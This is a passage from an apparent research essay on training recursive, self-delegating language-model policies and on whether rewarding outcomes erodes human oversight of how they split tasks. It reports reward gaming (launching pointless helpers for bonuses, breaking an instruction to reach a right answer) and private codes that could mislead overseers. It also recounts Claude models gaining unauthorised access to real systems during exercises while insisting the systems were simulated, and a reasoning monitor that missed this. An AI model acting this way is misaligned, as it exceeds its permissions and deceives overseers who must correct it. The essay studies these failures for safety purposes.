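| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 46.1 | 43% | 18.4 |
| After reinforcement learning on the artificial tasks | 52.9 | 45% | 16.1 |
| RLM-27B, after imitation | 58.5 | 97% | 6.5 |

RLM-27B gained 12.4 points, an improvement of 26.9%. Much of the gain came from a few benchmarks, and the version trained by reinforcement learning scored higher on four of the eight. Opus also designed the artificial tasks with the real benchmarks in view, and several reused the wording of the benchmark questions with different documents. The result is therefore better evidence of how well a known strategy can be taught than of how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

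For the safety argument, the last two rows matter more than the headline gain. With the same starting model and the same artificial tasks, rewarding answers did not produce the program that Opus outlined, while imitation largely did. Opus's outlines are about 15 lines long, so a person can read one and decide whether it makes sense. Training the root to imitate a program that a person has approved would bring it much closer to the original proposal than rewarding its answers does, even though a machine wrote the first draft.

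### Kimi's trained orchestrator

The largest publicly described example comes from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Its Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator, a root that creates helpers and runs many of them at once. Moonshot trained it with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. According to a survey by Chenchen Zhang (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the company reported up to 100 helpers and 1,500 coordinated steps in one task for K2.5, and 300 helpers and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. These figures describe the size of the system in use, and there is no independent confirmation that they also describe its training.

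Chenchen Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public case of trained orchestration. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but their public documents don't show whether the companies used reinforcement learning to train the coordination.

If an orchestrator like this can get the answer by working alone, a reward for right answers gives it no reason to involve helpers or finish sooner. Developers can also reward properties of the whole system, and the survey lists speed-up from parallel work, correct splitting of the task and good combination of results. Each added reward gives the model something new to exploit. If the archivist gets a bonus for every copy at work, she can launch a hundred copies and give them pointless questions. If the bonus is for completed subtasks, she can hand out ones too easy to fail. Rewarding speed is safer only if a wrong answer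 gets nothing, since the fastest way to finish is to guess.

The survey divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create a helper, which helper to use, how to communicate, how to combine the replies, and when to stop. As of May 2026, Chenchen Zhang had found no published reinforcement learning method aimed explicitly at deciding when to stop. This matters for large trees, where the root can keep hundreds of helpers running if it never decides it has enough evidence.

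*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested K2.5 and nine other models as orchestrators on 400 examples from eight kinds of task. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer by itself, and every model chose helpers from the same pool. K2.5 kept the most helpers running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The number of helpers running at once is evidently a poor measure of how well a model has divided the work.

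K2.5 was the best open model at two tasks that depend on giving helpers suitable roles, but its average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 50.5% for GPT-5.4. The test does not isolate the effect of Moonshot's training, because it includes no version of K2.5 without that training and does not use Moonshot's own software. Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade the orchestrators' work. Across models, the grades were lowest for combining replies, the step in which the root must decide what to conclude from its helpers' reports.

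### The case for learning to delegate

Developers who favour learned delegation object that someone has to design a fixed scheme for each kind of task. A scheme for summarising novels, for example, will not find the cause of a server failure. Gao and colleagues argue that fixed roles and channels limit how far such systems can extend to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues similarly left all management of long texts to the model. They regard a recursive run as a form of reasoning that developers can improve by training, as they have with ordinary chains of reasoning, and they hope this will become a new way to make models more capable.

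Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab also argue that an agent that keeps its entire history in view needs new examples for each new domain, because it has to learn to act in ever longer and less familiar histories. They argue that a root that has learned to split, delegate and count can reuse that skill wherever the helpers can handle the parts.

Telling a model to delegate can also fail where training succeeds. The researchers gave RLM-27B chains of four tasks, each of which unlocked the next. The model solved all four in 55% of cases when it worked through the chain in a single run. When the researchers instructed it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy, the rate fell to 47%. After they trained it on examples of the same procedure, the rate rose to 78%.

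But in those examples someone had scripted the step that passed the tasks on, just as Opus had designed the splits for RLM-27B. Outside advice also helped untrained models. On a benchmark of problems with interdependent parts, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 solved 39% alone, 51% as a recursive model, and 66% as a recursive model with hints on how to break the problems up. Without the hints, recursion cut its score on the mathematics problems from 26% to under 6%.

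There is a good case for training a model to delegate, but a weaker one for letting outcome reward determine how it splits tasks. Training on outcome reward produced splits that worked on much longer versions of the same tasks, but designed splits did better on average on the harder benchmarks. That may change as models improve, because a stronger starting model will more often try good splits, which reward can then reinforce.

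### What stays fixed and what the root can still change

Freezing the helper helps most with the condition that messages keep their ordinary meaning. The root has to write requests that the helper already understands, and training does not change how the helper replies. There is no strict guarantee of this when the models share weights, though the label checks found little evidence of a problem. Neither arrangement controls how the root interprets a reply.

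A developer can also test a frozen helper once, and the results will still hold after further training of the root, although the root may send the helper kinds of request that the test did not include. Because the helper receives no reward, training does not teach it to slant its reports towards whatever makes the final answer look right.

Freezing the helpers does not improve the other three conditions at the root. Reinforcement learning on answers still has no target that anyone can describe in advance, as is clear from the opposite habits the two Qwen models developed. Training still makes each split more or less likely according to what happens after it, so a senseless request like Pi's can earn full reward. No overseer, stronger or weaker, judges the split. If the root sorts the archive by length, postmark and opening words, a frozen helper will read its strange batch as carefully as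 any other and report accurately on what it finds.

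## Experiments that train every call in the tree

When training adjusts the helpers as well as the root, the developer can either give every helper the root's score or give each one a node-local reward, which requires something to judge the helper's own subtask. Node-local rewards are the closest thing in the current training of recursive policies to approval-based amplification, in which an overseer judges each piece of work.

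### How Recursive Agent Optimization scores a node

Gandhi and colleagues train their recursive policy at every node of the tree. Each node earns

reward = own success + λ × average success of its immediate children.

Success is a number between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. The second term, the delegation bonus, is zero for a node without children. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to 0.4 for questions about long documents, where they wanted to help the model start delegating, and to 0 for their other two benchmarks.

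The test for success depends on the task. In a crafting game, a program checks whether a child made the items its parent asked for. For document questions and web research, GPT-5-mini grades the child's work as a pass or a fail and gives a short reason. Otherwise, the child counts as successful if the root succeeds.

The training program then subtracts a baseline, the average reward of the root nodes in the other trees grown for the same task (Gandhi and colleagues grow eight trees per task). The policy generates its subtasks as it goes, so there are usually no other attempts at a child's subtask, which would be a more natural comparison. Using the roots instead may make the updates noisier, but it does not bias them. The trees are independent, so the baseline does not depend on what the child wrote, and its effect on the update averages out to zero.

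Suppose the archivist splits her letters between two helpers, and the second helper splits her share between two more. The archivist gives a wrong answer, although the first helper's report and one of the two reports at the bottom are right. Three other trees attempt the same question and one gets it right, so the baseline is 1/3 when λ is 0. Now suppose that λ is 0.4, that all the children of the successful root succeeded, and that half the children of each of the two failed roots did. The successful root's reward is then 1.4 and each failed root's is 0.2, so the baseline is 0.6.

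| Node | Own success | Push if all nodes share the root's result | Push with λ = 0 | Push with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archivist (root) | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| First helper | 1 | −0.33 | +0.67 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 |
| Second helper | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Bottom helper, right | 1 | −0.33 | +0.67 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 |
| Bottom helper, wrong | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 |

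Node-local scores reward the two accurate helpers even though the tree failed.

In the archivist's full tree, 2,000 of the 2,211 nodes are at the lowest level, so adding up all the pushes equally would mostly train the model to read small batches of letters. To correct for this, Gandhi and colleagues divide each node's push by the number of nodes at its depth, which gives every level the same total weight. The root of the full tree then counts as much as all 2,000 helpers at the bottom together, and the root of the small tree counts twice as much as any one helper.

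### What a parent is credited with

With λ at 0, a parent's reward includes no term for its children. But the objective that Gandhi and colleagues write down averages the reward over subtasks at every depth. The policy writes those subtasks, so a parent could raise the average by writing easier ones. An exact gradient of that objective would credit the parent's text with its descendants' rewards.

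The estimator they train with leaves this part out. It scales the weight change for each node's text by that node's own reward minus the baseline, so a parent gets credit for a subtask it wrote only if the parent's own task later succeeds.

This removes one bad incentive, since a parent gains nothing by handing out trivial questions to raise its children's scores. But the root's choice of how to split the task gets exactly the same signal as under a shared outcome reward, as the first row of the table shows. If sorting letters by length, postmark and opening words leads to more right answers than sorting by date, training still strengthens that split. Node-local scores change how training treats the helpers' work, but they don't give anyone influence over the split at the root. A helper that delegates further also gets credit for its own split according to whether its subtask succeeds.

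With λ above 0, the parent gains from its children's success, so it again has an incentive to write easy subtasks. Gandhi and colleagues reward the share of children that succeed because rewarding the number of successful children made the model launch many unnecessary ones. A parent can still raise the share by asking only easy questions. At λ = 0.4, though, this adds at most 0.4 to its reward, while solving its own task adds 1.

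### Results on three benchmarks

The crafting game, TextCraft-Synth, has invented recipes in which making one item may first require making several others. Gandhi and colleagues trained on puzzles with four to six layers of recipes and also tested on puzzles with seven to nine. Oolong-Real has questions about long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games. DeepDive has questions that take a chain of web searches to answer, such as one on the release year of a film about a legend involving the last ruler of a Southeast Asian state.

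| Benchmark | Single agent | Recursive policy |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, easy | 97% | 100% |
| TextCraft-Synth, medium | 87% | 98% |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard | 20% | 88% |
| Oolong-Real, average score | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% |

The hard crafting puzzles give the strongest evidence for training a model to delegate. The single agent had the same starting model and enough context for every puzzle, so limited context does not explain its failures. Even counting the best of 25 attempts at each puzzle, it solved only 48% of the hard ones.

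The other comparisons are weaker. On Oolong-Real, the single agent trained with a 32,000-token limit on documents of at least 55,000 tokens, so it could only learn shortcuts such as searching for keywords. DeepDive had only 50 test questions, of which the recursive policy solved 20 and the single agent 12. On questions that both solved, the recursive policy took 18 times as long. On an easier task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive policy learned faster at first but ended up no better.

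The models also received advice on how to divide the work. For crafting, the instructions strongly recommended delegating intermediate items and splitting complex tasks into independent parts. For documents, they suggested pieces of about 32,000 characters and forbade keyword search. Advice alone helped little on Lyu and colleagues' own set of crafting puzzles, where letting an untrained model delegate raised its success rate from 23% to 26%, while Recursive Agent Optimization raised it to 69%. Because of the advice, the policies started from splits that people had recommended, and nobody measured how far training moved them from those splits.

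### Whether local judgement costs performance

Developers are unlikely to adopt safer training if it makes their models worse. The earlier comparison between separate scores and a shared reward was part of a larger test by Gandhi and colleagues. They trained four versions of the policy on the medium crafting puzzles for 100 steps, varying whether a helper got its own score or the root's and whether each depth had equal weight.

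| Score for each helper | Equal weight per depth | No depth weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Its own success | 89% | 75% |
| The root's success | 79% | 61% |

Scoring each helper separately improved the result by 10 points with depth weighting and 14 without it. The weighting mattered more, adding 18 points with a shared reward and 14 with separate scores, and a shared reward with weighting beat separate scores without it. But separate scoring helped in both cases, so in this experiment a developer who cared only about performance would have had a reason to use it.

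This result was obtained under favourable conditions, because the judge was a program that checked exactly whether a child had made the right items. Few real subtasks can be checked that way. Both versions also trained the root on its own success, so the experiment compares ways of judging helpers but does not show what would be lost by judging the root on how it split the task.

A local check can also catch failures when the final answer is right by luck. In the lucky run that Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab recorded with the coding agent Pi, a judge who compared the helper's counts with the file would have given the helper a failing grade.

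In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a less exact judge on harder material. They trained a 124-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web, using one policy as both the main agent and its helpers. They trained the main agent on whether its final answer was right. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged each helper's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. It received the original question, the correct answer, the helper's instructions, the report and the search results behind it, but not the main agent's answer or whether that answer was right.

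The label determines whether the helper receives the team's shared push, *A*. A helpful report gets the larger of *A* and 0, so it is never penalized for the team's failure. A harmful report gets the smaller of *A* and 0, so it never gains from the team's success. A neutral report gets *A* unchanged. The judge counts a report as helpful if it rules out a plausible wrong answer with evidence, while a correct guess without evidence is only neutral.

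| Training | Right answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on the main agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Then on all agents, shared result | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Then on all agents, gated by the judge | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

The accuracy differences are small, and two of the three kinds of reinforcement learning left the model slightly worse than it started. Again, though, local judgement did not reduce performance. The third row matters for the safety argument because the reports became less useful to an outside reader under a shared result. This is what we would expect if a final reward keeps work readable only where that helps the score, but the cause could be something else, since the same training also shortened the longest chain of search steps from about 403 to 323. The improvement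 in the last row is less surprising, because the reports were scored by the same judge used to train them.

At a much larger scale, a shared reward can work well enough by itself. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as an organisation rather than a tree. A chief executive hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights, and they coordinate through a message board. The shared reward applies equally to every word that any of them writes. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

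The experiment included no version with separate scores, so it can't show that they would have added nothing. But each update drew on at least 200 groups of 16 attempts, compared with 16 groups of eight in Gandhi and colleagues' work. With so many attempts, much of the unfair credit and blame cancels out. Node-local scores may therefore matter most to developers who can run only a few attempts, and the performance argument for judging helpers could weaken as training runs grow.

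Two earlier systems also trained helpers together with the agent that directs them. In *The Era of Agentic Organization*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave an organiser and its workers the same training signal, based on the final answer plus a capped bonus for keeping workers busy. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a main thread and its branches together, and added scores for individual tokens to guide when the model branches and returns.

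### A marking scheme fixed in advance

A pass or fail grade cannot distinguish excellent work from work that barely succeeds, and using an outside judge for every node is expensive. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu et al.) instead uses the success criteria that each parent writes as a rubric, with weights that add up to 1. The system freezes the rubric before the child starts, so the parent cannot adjust it to suit what the child produces.

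When the child finishes, another call to the same policy first decides whether the child completed the subtask. If not, the score is 0. Otherwise, the call scores each criterion from 0 to 1 and takes the weighted average. For example, the archivist might ask a helper for every letter in a batch that mentions a fault, with a weight of 0.5 for finding them all, 0.3 for naming the writer and recipient, and 0.2 for quoting the relevant words. If the helper scores 0.8, 1 and 0.5, the helper's total is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. The root's score still comes from an outside check of the final answer.

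A rubric is useful only if good work scores higher on it than bad work. To train the parent to write such rubrics, Lyu and colleagues copy the situation at the moment of delegation and run the same subtask eight times. A program or an outside model then labels each run a success or a failure. For every pair of one success and one failure, the rubric incurs a loss of

max(0, margin − success's score + failure's score).

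With a margin of 0.1, the loss is zero when a success scores 0.8 and a failure scores 0.6. If the failure scores 0.9 instead, the loss is 0.2. A subtask on which all eight runs succeed or all eight fail provides no pairs, so training skips it. The rubric only has to rank attempts at the same subtask correctly, so differences in difficulty between subtasks do not matter.

Lyu and colleagues call the credit for delegations in successful trees the leaf-coverage reward. It applies only to the words that state the subtask. The small tree above has three leaf nodes, so a correct final answer would have earned the archivist 1/3 for her request to the first helper and 2/3 for her request to the second. Because the answer was wrong, both requests earn 0.

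This reward is a crude measure of how well a task is split. An archivist who passes her whole task unchanged to a single helper earns the full reward of 1, because every leaf lies beneath that request. Lyu and colleagues intend the reward to favour delegations that carry a large, well-defined part of the work, but one cannot tell from the number of leaves whether the part is well defined.

They tested the method on crafting puzzles and on TextWorld-Sync, a set of cooking tasks in a shared kitchen where helpers may need the same knife or stove. Every helper can do sensible work on its own dish and the meal can still fail.

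| Version | Crafting | Shared kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization (pass or fail for each node) | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Own rubric scores, no training of rubrics | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Own rubric scores, trained rubrics | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same plus leaf coverage (full method) | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The full method beat Recursive Agent Optimization by 5.38 points on crafting and by 13.14 in the kitchen. Before the model learned to write rubrics well, they made little difference there, and most of the gain came from training them against verified results. Leaf coverage helped only in the kitchen, mostly on the hardest tasks. The full method's average varied by about 3.5 points across three runs.

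Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge subtasks makes the policy better at doing them, because the same weights do both. But in one of their tests, they trained the rubrics while still scoring the child calls as pass or fail, and success fell to 45.6% in the kitchen and rose to 72.5% on crafting. In the kitchen, then, learning to judge did not help by itself, and the child calls improved only when they were scored with the better rubrics.

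The method reduces the need for outside judgement but doesn't remove it. In the kitchen it cut calls to an outside model from about 148,000 to 36,000, but training took nearly twice as long. The version that used no outside labels for subtasks (second row) did no better in the kitchen than training on ordinary pass-or-fail scores.

### When a model marks its own copies

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's marks could still drift from real success. They have tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, on two artificial benchmarks.

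Some earlier methods reward a rubric for spreading out the scores of different attempts, since a rubric that gives every attempt the same score is useless. When Lyu and colleagues added such a reward, success on crafting fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. The spread is just as large if the rubric ranks every failure above every success. A rubric can also increase the spread by finding meaningless differences between attempts that all failed, and the helpers then learn from those differences.

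When verified results guided the rubrics, a much larger outside judge had no clear advantage over self-marking at this scale. In the crafting game, the policy with trained rubrics reached 74.8%, compared with 73.1% when the outside model, Kimi, wrote and applied the rubrics. The gap is within the variation between runs, and Kimi had not been trained to write these rubrics.

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, limit the danger differently. They train a single agent rather than a tree of calls. The agent grades its own attempt on a fixed list of skills, such as navigation or interpreting results, but the grades only divide up the reward that the environment has already given. If an attempt earns 0.6 and gets grades of 5, 3 and 1 out of 5, the three skills receive 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If all three grades were 5, the skills' rewards would still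 add up to 0.6. However, if some skills have more weight in training than others, generous grades for those skills can still raise an attempt's final score. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11.5 points on a long science game, but made no clear difference on two benchmarks with less varied subtasks.

For a recursive policy, this rule would stop helpers from inflating their marks, but their credit would again depend on the final answer. If the tree fails and the environment gives a reward of 0, there is nothing to divide, so even an accurate helper gets no credit.

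### How close this comes to an amplified overseer

Node-local rewards are partly like the ratings of an amplified overseer, because a helper's score depends on its own subtask and doesn't change with what the parent later does with the report. This separation between nodes resembles the one MONA imposes between steps.

A separate score from an outside judge also weakens the pressure towards private codes, such as using "certain" to mean any hint of a fault. A helper that overstates the evidence risks a fail, and gains nothing if its parent correctly discounts the claim. A judge with the same weights as the parent offers less protection because it may have learned to read "certain" the same way. The parent could also use that private meaning in the rubric. Training the rubrics against verified outcomes limits this only where those outcomes depend on the word's plain meaning.

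In other respects, these judges differ from the proposed overseer, who becomes stronger as the model improves because she can call on it for help. GPT-5-mini stays the same throughout training. On Oolong-Real, the recursive policy it had judged ended with a score of 0.32, close to the 0.35 that Gandhi and colleagues cite for GPT-5-mini itself. The judge may still have been reliable, because judging a helper's short extract is easier than answering a question about the whole transcript. In Lyu and colleagues' method, the judge improves along with the policy, but it is a single call to the policy with no helpers of its own, so its only advantage over the child it marks is that it can see the finished work.

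The judges also mostly decide whether a subtask succeeded, whereas an overseer would ask whether the work was a sensible step. The instructions that Gandhi and colleagues wrote for GPT-5-mini do partly cover how the work was done. On Oolong-Real, the judge must fail a helper that found the right answer by keyword search without reading the text. On DeepDive, it must fail a node that passes on nearly its whole task without doing any real work, even if the answer is right, and it should accept delegation only when the subtasks are concrete, distinct and useful. The instructions for judging DeepDive's root also allow a penalty for pointless subtasks. To that extent, the training behind the 40% result on DeepDive combined outcomes with a form of approval.

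But the judge reads the record after the work is finished. If the policy sorts the archive by length, postmark and opening words, the batches are concrete and distinct, and a right answer gives the judge good reason to call the split useful. MONA's overseer would have to rate the split without seeing the answer.

Earlier steps within a node also still get credit for later results. On the crafting and research tasks, a node can take up to 25 steps, all of which share its final score. If a helper's early step makes its later report look better supported than it is, and the judge passes the report, training reinforces that early step too. Myopic training would rate the step separately.

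Of the four conditions, node-local rewards help most with judging steps on their merits, though only between nodes. They can help keep messages plain if the judge is an outside reader. They provide an overseer, but it may have little or no advantage over the model. None of the scores above gives training a target that anyone could describe in advance.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCAD*, partly supply such a target by replacing the helpers' judge with a teacher. One policy both plans and carries out subtasks, but the planner can only delegate or finish, and a helper cannot delegate further. A second, frozen model reads exactly what the helper has read and scores each token the helper writes by

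log(teacher's probability / helper's probability).

On average, this pushes the helper towards writing what the teacher would write in its place. The method also rewards the helper if its tree does better than the others, but doesn't penalize it if the tree does worse. Across 11 text benchmarks, the method beat the best alternative by 4.48 points on average and reached about 46%, roughly the teacher's score. If the teacher closely imitated a person, the helpers' work would be near what HCH requires.

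The planner, however, has no teacher. It learns from final results, including comparisons between trees with the same subtasks and reports up to a point where the planner chose differently. Wu, Zhao and colleagues thus train the helpers to copy a known model, but they still use outcome reward to train the planner's choice of subtasks.

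## Recorded behaviour of policies trained on outcomes

Benchmark scores measure how often a trained tree reaches the right answer but not how it divides the work. Gandhi and colleagues also recorded how many levels deep their policies delegated, how often helpers ran at the same time, and how much text each run used. In the table, the root is level 0, and the comparison of text use covers tasks that both the recursive policy and the single agent could do.

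| Benchmark | Depth limit in testing | Depth of successful runs | Calls that ran in parallel | Tokens compared with the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 12 | rises with the puzzle, up to about 10 | 83.9% | about one fifth |
| Questions on long transcripts | 2 | nearly always 1 | not given | 21 times |
| Web research | 4 | 2.9 to 4 on average | 1.6% | 28 times |

In the crafting game, the delegation tree got deeper as the puzzles needed more layers of recipes. On the hardest puzzles it went deeper than six levels, the limit during training. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that training taught their agents when to delegate and how much. The crafting depths are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the policy can see how many layers of crafting an item needs when it looks the item up, and its instructions suggest a budget of eight to ten steps per layer. A person with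 that information would probably build much the same tree. On the transcripts, too, a policy that follows its instructions uses one layer of helpers, because the instructions recommend pieces of about 32,000 characters and forbid further delegation of anything that short.

Advice in the instructions explains less of the difference in parallel calls, because the instructions for crafting and for web research both explained how to run helpers at the same time, and both policies started from the same 4-billion-parameter model. The tasks themselves differ, since two ingredients often don't depend on each other, while a research question may require finding a ruler before looking for the legend about him. Running helpers together made the recursive policy 2.5 times as fast as the single agent on hard crafting puzzles, although it took 2.8 times as many steps. The policies evidently fitted their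 calls to the task, but it is less clear whether they learned this from the reward, because Gandhi and colleagues give these figures only for trained policies.

In web research, the deepest branch of the tree averaged 2.9 levels on questions that the single agent could also answer, and 4, the limit, on questions that only the recursive policy answered. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy does more work on harder questions. Depth alone does not show this, because a tree could also reach the limit if each node passed most of its task to the next, which the judge was instructed to penalise.

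### A lapse in training and a bonus that backfired

Between about steps 40 and 80 of training on the transcripts, the policy fell into the habit of printing the whole document into the root's context, which used up the context window. It then went back to splitting the text among helpers. Gandhi and colleagues do not explain the lapse, but the way they scored helpers may have caused it. A helper passed only if it printed its piece and read it, or handed it on to helpers of its own. Because the root has the same weights as its helpers, rewarding helpers for printing could also have made the root more likely to print, even though its text was far too long.

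Training on reward corrected this habit because it interfered with correct answers, and would not have corrected an equally strange habit that left the answers correct. Someone who examined only the finished policy would not have known that the policy ever had the habit.

A second failure came from the reward. Gandhi and colleagues tried two versions of the delegation bonus on crafting, each for 50 training steps and with a weight of 0.4. The first version rewarded a node for the share of its children that succeeded, and the second for the number. Under the second version, three successful children add 1.2 to a node's reward, more than the 1 it gets for finishing its own task. The policy began to launch large numbers of helpers on easy and unnecessary subtasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and after step 40 the success rate fell sharply. Training with the first version stayed stable.

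A program checked each subtask exactly, so the failure did not depend on deceiving a judge. The helpers correctly made the items their parents requested, but much of this work was pointless. An overseer who asked whether each request made sense would have objected at once, whereas checking whether each request succeeded made the problem worse.

Gandhi and colleagues could see the failure in their training curves because it added time and then reduced accuracy, but milder waste might go unnoticed. On the web research questions that both agents solved, the recursive policy took 121 steps on average and the single agent about five. The bonus was zero for those questions, so the reward did not depend on the resources a run used. Only the step limit and the judge, which should fail a helper for wasteful delegation, discourage waste. In crafting, by contrast, delegation reduced the amount of text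 used, because a single agent has to carry its whole history through hundreds of steps while each helper starts without that history.

### Runs by models without training in recursion

Zhang and colleagues described four runs step by step, all from GPT-5 or Qwen3-Coder. Both models had instructions for using recursion but no training in it. The runs are therefore weak evidence of what outcome reward produces, but they show the kind of behaviour it would have to start from. This matters because reward mostly strengthens habits that a model already has.

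Some of this behaviour is close to what a person would do. In one case, GPT-5 was given 1,000 documents and asked who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. It used its own knowledge to guess names for the dish and the region, then searched for them. It found a promising article, asked a helper to read it, and confirmed the reply with two more calls. The answer was right, and the run cost about eight cents.

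Qwen3-Coder did more redundant work. It was asked to list every pair of users who had posed certain kinds of question. In its first turn, it had subcalls label the questions, built the list in code and stored it in a variable. If the labels were correct, so was the list. But the model kept checking its work, repeated the labelling several times with new subcalls, and finally wrote out a different, wrong answer instead of returning the stored list.

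In a third run, Qwen3-Coder had to decide which of two labels was more common among 3,182 questions. It wrote a function that made one subcall per question, whereas GPT-5 would make about ten calls in total. Its answer was correct, but the code for one of its counts stops after 1,000 questions, although the model had been told not to estimate. If the model based its answer on that count, it got the right answer by breaking an instruction.

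A reward for the final answer would strengthen the needless calls and any forbidden estimate in the third run. It would also weaken the first turn of the second run, even though that turn was better work.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted runs by how the root first split the task. Models often recovered from a bad first split, but a good one still improved the result overall. More delegation did not reliably help. When helpers could delegate too, Qwen3-Coder's score on labelling and counting fell from 48 to 26, while GPT-5's score on listing pairs rose from 58 to 65.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to mistakes in its code, which each further layer of calls can repeat. The number of calls did not reliably indicate success either. Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 calls in its successful runs on labelling and counting, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B tended to make more calls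 when it failed.

### How to measure drift from human splits

Depth, parallel calls and cost cannot show whether a policy divides work as people would. If the archivist sorts her letters into ten batches by date, she gets one layer of ten helpers working at once. A policy that made ten batches based on length, postmark and opening words would produce the same tree. The training studies described so far do not compare a policy's splits with human ones, or ask people to rate its subcalls before and after training.

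A direct measurement would need three sets of material for the same tasks:

1. Splits written by people who have the same tools as the root and the same limited view of the text. Each task needs several people, because two archivists may also disagree.
2. First splits from copies of the policy saved before, during and after training, with several attempts per task.
3. Ratings from other people, who see all these splits in random order without knowing who wrote them or whether the final answer was right.

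Raters should say separately whether they would have thought of the split themselves and whether, having seen it, they accept it as sensible. Sorting letters by correspondent might score low on the first question and high on the second, and that kind of drift is welcome. The safety argument does not cover a split that scores low on both. Raters could also read single subcalls and say what the helper should do and why the parent call needs the answer.

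For tasks like the archive, one can compare two splits by counting pairs of letters. The splits agree on a pair if both put the two letters in the same batch or both put them in different batches. Suppose one split divides six letters into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another into {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. There are 15 pairs. Both splits keep two of them together and five apart, so they agree on 7 of 15, or 47%. With many small batches, almost any two splits will keep most pairs apart, so the score needs a correction for chance agreement. Drift is then

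average disagreement between policy and people − average disagreement between two people.

If two archivists disagree with each other on 30% of pairs and the policy disagrees with them on 35% before training, its drift is 5 points. If the policy disagrees with them on 60% after training, its drift is 30 points, so training has added 25 points.

Because Gandhi and colleagues told their policies how to split tasks, a fair test would include runs without those instructions. It would also need a second policy, trained from the same starting model on the same tasks by imitation or approval, to distinguish drift caused by rewarding outcomes from drift caused by training in general.

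This would only require rating the splits near the root, which are few and have the largest effect, rather than all 2,211 nodes of the archivist's tree. Four attempts at each of fifty tasks by each of three saved copies of the policy would give 600 splits. At two minutes per split, one rater could finish in 20 hours.

If the measurement found drift, the next step would be to explain it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has worked on a related problem with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait of a model more common. If a tendency to use splits that raters reject is such a trait, the framework might help separate splits that spread because they work from splits that spread for some other reason.

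### How single agents behave when they pursue results

If measurement showed that people had little influence on how a policy splits tasks, the argument for trusting a tree of humans would no longer apply to it. The policy would be an ordinary outcome-optimised agent that happens to call copies of itself. The best available evidence of how it would behave would then be the recorded behaviour of single agents trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

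In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises with fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic faulted the models for recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task, and for biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on.

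Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong signs that they were real. Anthropic edited what the model could see and restarted it from various points in the run. Stronger signs of a real system made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that the attack was unauthorised. A third model realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it kept going.

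These models gave too little weight to everything other than the assigned task, which is the failure one would fear from a reward that depends only on results. Anthropic found no goal beyond that task and no attempt to hide evidence.

But the link to reward is not established. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that those runs were not directly rewarding it. More training aimed at good conduct made the biased reasoning rarer. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Such conduct did not require a faulty connection either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised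 actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

Anthropic later ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. This bears on the condition that an overseer be stronger than the model, because an overseer who relies on the model's account of its situation can repeat the model's mistake.

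### Models that reason about their own training

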